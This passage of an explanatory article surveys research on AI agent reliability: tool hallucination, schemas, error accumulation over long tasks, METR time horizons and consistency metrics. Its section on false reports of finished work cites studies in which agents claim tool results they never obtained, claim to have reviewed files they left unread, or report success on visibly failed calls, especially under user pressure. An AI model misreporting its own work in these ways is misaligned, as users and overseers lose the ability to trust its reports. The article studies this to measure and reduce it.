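| Version of the model | Hallucinated, no tool | Hallucinated, distractor | Reward on tool-use problems |
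|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the increase, since the version trained without reasoning got only slightly worse. A general decline in instruction-following is also an unlikely explanation, because the model's scores on two tests of that ability fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Overfitting to tool-use data cannot fully explain the increase either, because tool hallucination also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model on school mathematics problems, with no tools involved.

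The version that reasoned also learned the training task much better, as its reward shows. Every problem in that task came with the tools needed to solve it, so training never rewarded the model for saying that a tool was missing. The experiment therefore can't rule out that some of the jump came from learning the task more thoroughly, and not from reasoning itself. Measurements inside the network are inconclusive. After mathematics training, the model's internal response to tool requests had changed far more than its response to mathematics problems, which looks like a side effect of the training. But after tool training, the two had changed by similar amounts.

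Telling the model not to use any tool it had not been given lowered hallucination in the no-tool test only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of good and bad responses to prefer honest ones lowered the rate to 55.8%, still well above the model's original rate, and also cut its reward on tool-use problems from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but two methods tried on one model are weak evidence for such a general claim.

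### Does reasoning make frontier models worse?

The training experiment used only a 7-billion-parameter model, but Yin and colleagues also compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of existing open models with up to about a trillion parameters. In every pair, the reasoning version hallucinated tools more often, though the differences were much smaller in the largest models. In the no-tool test, the hallucination rate rose from 1.0% to 4.4% for Kimi-K2 and from 10.8% to 17.6% for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. In some pairs, the versions differ in more than reasoning because each had its own further training.

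Results on closed models are mixed. In the *AgentAbstain* tests, a missing tool was the easiest of eight reasons to hold back. In pairs where the model had completed the normal version of the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held back every time, while GPT-5.1 did so 46.4% of the time. These tests did not compare the same model with and without reasoning.

Three other benchmarks did compare models with and without reasoning. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests written answers over several turns of conversation, found that reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%. *CCTU* (2026), which tests tool use under complicated constraints, found that reasoning helped most models but not Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. In one failed CCTU run, a model never called a tool because it assumed it had already done so. In the terminal tests by Liu, Gangal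 and colleagues, reasoning raised the accuracy of both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. But on questions whose answer was "cannot determine", GPT-5.5 did worse at three of its four reasoning settings than without reasoning.

That last result is the closest match in a frontier model to Yin and colleagues' finding. Together, these studies raise the concern that reasoning can make a model less likely to report that it lacks what it needs, but they don't support a general rule that reasoning increases hallucination. None of them repeats the training experiment on a frontier model, so the cause in frontier models remains unknown.

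### What a schema can prevent

Developers can stop an agent from calling invented tools by constraining its output to a schema, which lists the permitted tools, the names of their arguments and the type of value each argument takes. A language model usually writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Under constrained decoding, the software running the model sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero, so the finished call always has a valid form.

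This removes some errors completely. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples such as a call to "todo.complete", which was not on the list of tools, and an argument written "PerPage" where the tool expected "perPage". *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that constraining Qwen2.5-7B raised its correct tool selection on one benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1%. In the chat case, a schema that accepted only a button number for a click would have prevented the malformed command that started the trouble.

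It would not have stopped the message to Mike, which was a valid call with the wrong contents. A schema can require that a recipient exist, but it can't check whether that recipient is the one the user meant. Where models already produce valid calls, correctness may not improve at all. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured a change of 0.0 percentage points for the Llama and Mistral models it tested.

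Constraints can even make the contents of a call worse. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters created calendar events. Its calls were always valid, with or without a strict schema, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% without the schema to 48.0% with it. Every failure under the schema included a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes. The result concerns one very small model, but it shows why fewer malformed calls do not prove that an agent has become more accurate.

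A schema can also remove the option of calling no tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of ten permitted tool names usually leaves out the answer "no tool". A model that must choose from the list may send a legal question to a weather service. In effect, the constraint replaces a call to an invented tool with the misuse of a real one. Adding a "None" entry may not be enough. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* included one, yet a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a reliability test fell from 83.6% to 60.9% under the constraint. According to the paper, the list probably biased the model towards calling a tool even when none was suitable.

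In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a valid but wrong value, for example replacing London with Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%.

### False reports of finished work

A run usually ends with a message to the user, and a schema for tool calls does not cover the claims in that message. Gurram found that agents reported results from tools without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this came from the scaffold, which allowed a model to write a tool call and a final answer in the same stretch of text. When both appeared, the scaffold accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. Stopping the model after each call and returning the real result would close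 this gap. The original scaffold is a good example of the ad hoc design that Dao and colleagues blame, because a small oversight in its code let an invented result reach the user.

Better scaffolds have not ended false reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context. Eight of the twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, ran in their makers' own coding software. The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed to have read everything or failed to mention the gap. Agents missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they opened every file.

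Smyth and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because they check the claim against the agent's records, not against its input or the world. It would count as hallucination under Zhang and colleagues' definition, since the claim contradicts the history in the agent's context. The rates apply to demanding reviews, which the researchers designed partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

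A different kind of structure, a required report format, also seems to help. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool call that had visibly failed and asked them to respond to the user. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. An instruction to be open about failures lowered this to 9.3%. Requiring a report with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered it to 0.8%, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

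Among the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate of false claims was close to zero when the user applied no pressure and reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between given answers. The four-field report came with new wording and rules, so the experiment can't show which part worked. Because every tool in the test failed, it is also unknown whether the format would make agents deny real successes.

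### Finding the step that caused the error

To repair a failed run, a developer needs to know where it went wrong. *AgentHallu*, the benchmark by Liu, Yang and colleagues, tests whether models can find the place. It contains 693 recorded runs, 443 of them hallucinated, with an average of 7.6 steps. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have produced the right final answer. If $y(\tau)$ is the answer from run $\tau$, $y^{\text{gt}}$ is the correct answer, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps generated again, then for a failed run

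$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{gt}}\,\}.$$

In the chat case, this rule would select the malformed click, because a correct click would have opened Mark's chat. Zhang and colleagues would place the hallucination at the message that followed. Both answers are useful to a designer, because a better definition of the click command would prevent this failure, while checking which chat is open before sending would also catch failed switches with other causes.

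Under standard prompting, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate, and the five closed models tested averaged 11.6% on them. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

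These figures come from hard cases, since Liu, Yang and colleagues discarded every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed about the error. Human annotators also initially agreed on which step contained the error only 77.9% of the time. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) instead plants errors in correct runs, as part of a set of about 42,000 pairs of factual and hallucinated samples. The location of each planted error is known in advance, so no human has to find it, but these errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make themselves.

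## Why do errors accumulate over long tasks?

A single malformed click led one agent to send a password to the wrong person, and a long task gives an agent hundreds of chances to make such a mistake. Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, its step accuracy. If one error ruins the run and the steps are independent, the agent gets through two steps with probability $p \times p$ and through $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The horizon length $H_s$ is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^{H_s} = s$ and taking logarithms gives

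$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of $s = 0.5$, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Half the runs still fail at that length, however. If 99% of runs have to succeed, an agent with 99.9% step accuracy can manage only about 10 steps.

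Real agents can correct their errors, and their accuracy varies from step to step. The formula accounts for neither. A coding agent that runs its tests can see a failure and fix it. If an agent with 99% step accuracy repairs nine of every ten errors before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 causes lasting damage, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Good error correction can therefore extend the horizon as much as a far more accurate model would. Step accuracy varies because some steps are harder than others and because an agent's earlier output can change its chance of getting the next step right.

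### Past mistakes make new ones likelier

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is difficult only because it is long. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words integers between −99 and 99. On every turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which word comes next), so the model is responsible only for execution, which means carrying out steps already chosen for it.

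Sinha and colleagues gave this task to open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy per turn would fall that fast only if that accuracy were about 95.5% or lower, and Qwen3-32B started well above that. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on. Wrong totals carried forward can't explain this decline, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

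The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone had an effect. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Even three models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, got worse when the history contained errors.

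A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a transcript full of wrong answers is another wrong answer. The household agent that kept repeating useless commands after failing to clean its knife may have been an example. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 48% of those in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (a set of research questions) resembled self-conditioning. However, judging which steps were wrong in such open-ended tasks is partly subjective.

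Thinking before answering removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue whatever came before. The second is that the context no longer contained the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. Another test gives some support to the second explanation, because models without thinking lasted longer when they could see only the most recent turns. Models prompted to write out their reasoning still conditioned on past errors, and instructions to recheck earlier answers gave mixed results and used up the context sooner.

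Thinking also let models execute many more steps within one turn. In this version of the task, the prompt lists all the words at once, and the score is the longest list that a model can add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. Among the thinking models of 2025, all since replaced by newer ones, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If step accuracy is constant, the formula gives an accuracy of 99.81% for 120 steps and 99.99% for 2,176, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step makes the horizon 18 times as long.

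### Wrong values carried forward

An old error can also persist without causing any new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a ledger of 400 records. For each record the model wrote a running count, a code and the sum of two numbers, and it had to flag any code it had seen before. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by 10 in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number and never recovered. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

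The model failed in different ways on other parts of the same task. Its error rate in recognizing repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200, partly because the later repeats were further from the originals. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count in all 20 runs but had little or no effect on its sums. A single figure for per-step accuracy can therefore hide several error rates that respond to different conditions. These results come from one small model, but the remedy for the count is easy to apply more widely, because a scaffold can track any value that ordinary code can compute and restate it at each step.

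Larger models have the same trouble with values that code can't track as easily. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis over many turns. Failures specific to long interactions made up 52% (GPT-5.4) to 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of all failures. In the largest group, the model handled the current turn correctly but built on a wrong intermediate result from an earlier turn. Failures to recall past information were less common.

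### Did reasoning models fail to reason?

The distinction between planning and execution helps settle much of a dispute that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack reasoning abilities that generalize to harder problems.

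Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests had caused much of the collapse. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted those cases as failures by the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism and repeats the experiment with only solvable cases.

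Lawsen's objection about the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen therefore suggests that models cut long answers short by choice, and cites outputs containing statements that the answer was being shortened. When Lawsen asked several leading models for a program to print the 15-disk solution, most of the programs were correct, in a small number of trials.

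Sinha and colleagues attribute the models' failures to execution, because the models followed the right plan for many moves before making a mistake. The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi supports this explanation, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve 5 disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, 8 disks (255 moves) 8% of the time, and 10 disks (1,023 moves) about three times in 100,000. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. Execution errors also explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference, because a model that already knows the algorithm gains nothing from reading it again.

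A constant error rate is a weaker explanation for the River Crossing results. With three pairs, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only about four valid moves. It made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and an error rate low enough for that would rarely spoil an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data. That suggests the model failed to find a plan. Even the Tower of Hanoi results don't fit a constant error rate perfectly, since Claude's first error came before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10.

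The two kinds of failure need different remedies. When a model knows the plan, it can write a program and let a computer execute it, as Lawsen's test showed. MAKER, a system that splits a task into single steps and takes votes on each one, instead makes execution more accurate. Neither approach supplies a plan that the model lacks.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of this human time. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, this is a constant hazard rate. It is the continuous version of $p^t$, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive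 substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $T_{50}$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The model also predicts that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as $T_{50}$, and 99% of the time on tasks about one seventieth as long. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

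People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would leave them a 0.4% chance at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.)

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis for agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites new fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

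$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls during the task if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. With these values, the Weibull model predicts higher success rates than the half-life model on tasks longer than $T_{50}$ and lower rates on shorter ones. Estimates of the task length an agent can handle with high reliability are very uncertain, because the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of the length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one twentieth of METR's.

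However, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling curve of this kind doesn't show that the hazard falls within any task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, which gets through each hour of them with probability 90%, and half are hard, with probability 10%. The agent then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 41%, the average of 81% and 1%. The hazard appears to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the first essay.

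Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 81% and 1%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal for any mixture of constant hazards. If the hazard falls during each task, the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance of success on a single task more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, that single task should be less than twice as long.

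This test gave no evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's public data. In the older of two data releases, it suggested a rising hazard for the five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the test included only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. An apparent rise might only mean that, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for agents increases faster than the time people need to complete them. The data therefore do not yet show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. Running the same task at several lengths would test this more directly.

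### Long contexts

As an agent's transcript grows, it can start making errors even if it has made none so far. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured this effect with 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. The study varied how much material the agent had to search while keeping each kind of task the same. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with about 8,000 tokens of material and 34.0% with 128,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 38.7%. In the longer runs, agents forgot instructions, subtly changed facts as they copied them, and stopped searching too early. Some of the decline is probably due to extra work, since more courses mean more exams to find and combine.

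Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by placing irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice items, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy still fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. These are old models, and the effect varied a great deal. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on each of four tasks. GPT-4o's results on a long-context test improved by up to 4% when it first copied out the relevant facts and then answered from a short prompt containing only that copy.

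### Stored memories

Some agents save records of finished tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks, so an error in one task can carry over into later ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studied this in EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, the agent answered 16.89% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.04% when it also stored every run it completed, but rose to 38.86% when it stored only the runs that had given the right answer.

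Errors accumulate because agents imitate what they retrieve. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output followed the stored output, including its errors, and the new faulty run then went into memory too. Filtering prevents this, but the best filter in the experiment compared each run with a known correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use doesn't have. Using a language model as the judge instead was less reliable. It raised EHRAgent's accuracy to 31.35%, but a driving agent's success rate was only 37.03%, below the 40.53% it achieved with a fixed memory.

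Deleting a bad record may not remove the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that write general rules for themselves from past runs. A faulty rule shapes later runs, and an agent that learns from those runs may write the same rule again after someone has deleted it. The paper compares agents that stored their rules with agents that kept only transcripts and results, wrote fresh guidance when a task needed it, and then discarded it. On the ALFWorld household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7% of the time when it stored its rules and 54.7% when it discarded its guidance. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained much less, from 92.7% to 96.0%.

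## Have better models made agents reliable?

Qwen3-Coder-Next's 96.0% success rate on the household tasks is an average over many games, so it doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same game every time. An agent's reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs, as distinct from its average success rate.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ tries, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds every time:

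$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries is practically certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but it succeeds on all eight only about 43% of the time. For an agent that succeeds on 50% of tries, those probabilities are 99.6% and 0.4%.

Which measure matters depends on how the agent is used. A programmer who can run tests on eight proposed patches needs only one that works, so pass@k is the right measure. If eight customers send an airline's agent the same refund request, the agent must handle all eight correctly.

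The average also doesn't show how failures are spread over tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. The first always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth, so it has a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task. The second succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its chance of doing this is only 43%. Any other agent with the same average has a chance between these two. The first agent is much easier to use, because someone can identify the tasks it fails and give them to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore recommend that benchmarks report whether all $k$ runs succeeded and treat average accuracy only as a measure of capability.

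### Twelve metrics and fifteen models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough attempt to measure these properties separately. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and divided them into twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web and working with files. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds.

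Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero where they could. Some variation remains at zero because of rounding and changes in server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and data formats that the tools used. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

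Outcome consistency shows how such a metric can be separate from accuracy. If $q$ is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, Rabanser and colleagues give the task a score of

$$(2q-1)^2$$

and average the scores over all tasks. A task that the agent completes five times out of five scores 1, and so does a task that it fails five times out of five. Three successes out of five score only 0.04. Five runs are few, though. An agent whose result on every task was a coin toss would still score about 0.2 on average, because some tasks would come out 4–1 or 5–0 by luck.

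The robustness metrics are ratios, so an agent that gets 60% of tasks right as written and 48% after rewording scores 0.8. The main predictability metric is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 or 1). An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97.

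| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches accuracy, whether it separates successes from failures, and both together | Confidence matches accuracy much better; separation improved only on τ-bench |
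| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how severe the violations are | Fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

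### What improved and what didn't

Outcome consistency was low in all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a weak model a good score if it fails the same tasks every time.

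In the robustness tests, most agents recovered when a tool timed out, but, oddly, many did worse when the same request was reworded. Rabanser and colleagues have in mind failures like a travel agent booking the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM". The latest models were usually better at this, but only modestly.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models, but calibrated confidence doesn't always show which runs failed. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help a person decide which runs to check. On GAIA, agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures did not noticeably improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

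Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than those without reasoning, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy did.

### How far the study can be trusted

The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks. The airline set originally had 50, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 in which earlier researchers had found wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and similar errors. Each remaining task counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Dropping the faulty tasks raised predictability and safety for nearly every agent, as expected, because a wrong answer key can make an agent that is right and confident look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. So faulty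 benchmarks explain some of what looks like unreliability in agents, but probably not their inconsistency.

The study also used one scaffold for each benchmark, a ReAct-style loop for GAIA and a simple tool-calling loop for τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues say other scaffolds could give quite different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and Codex. This matters for Dao and colleagues' argument because changing the model while keeping the scaffold fixed shows roughly how much reliability better models add by themselves, but not how much a better scaffold would add.

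### Is reliability just capability under another name?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable automatically, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence. They answer that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that agents will remain well short of it because developers keep building harder benchmarks.

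The objection is somewhat stronger than that, because high accuracy limits inconsistency even below 100%. An agent with 99% average accuracy must have at least a 92% chance of eight straight successes on a randomly chosen task, and with 99.9% the chance is at least 99.2%. Better models therefore eventually bring consistency on a fixed set of tasks. But the guarantee is weak at 80% or 90% accuracy, where most interesting work is. High accuracy on one wording of a task also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another.

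The remaining failures matter less when a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants while the tools were still far from reliable, because a person could review each change.

### Longer tasks, at 50% and at 80%

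Capability, meanwhile, has grown very fast. METR estimates an agent's horizon by fitting a curve that relates its success on software tasks to the time people need for them, then finding the task length at which predicted success is 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

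| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's 80% figure for GPT-5. The figures for Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

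In the table, success on tasks that take a person about an hour rose from roughly one in two to four in five within a year, which supports Kwa and colleagues. But the 50% horizon grew at least twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold, which fits better with Rabanser and colleagues. An agent that can complete half of all day-long tasks reaches 80% success, still a weak standard of dependability, only on tasks of about an hour.

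The second reading is less certain than it looks from the table. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. METR also enlarged its set of tasks between the second and third rows, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. If so, scores of 15 and 25 minutes barely differ. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

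The 99% horizon matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended, but METR does not publish one. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume a 50% success rate on the mixed group, its chance of eight straight successes on a random task is about 33%, compared with 0.4% if the rate were 50% on every task. So GPT-5 is much more consistent than its average suggests, although METR normally runs each task only six times, which is too few to show that an agent always succeeds. An agent with a true success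 rate of 90% passes all six runs 53% of the time.

Since Opus 4.6, models have largely become too capable for the tests to measure well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take people eight hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave the next version, Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at least on tasks with checkable results.

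### Work that a program can't grade

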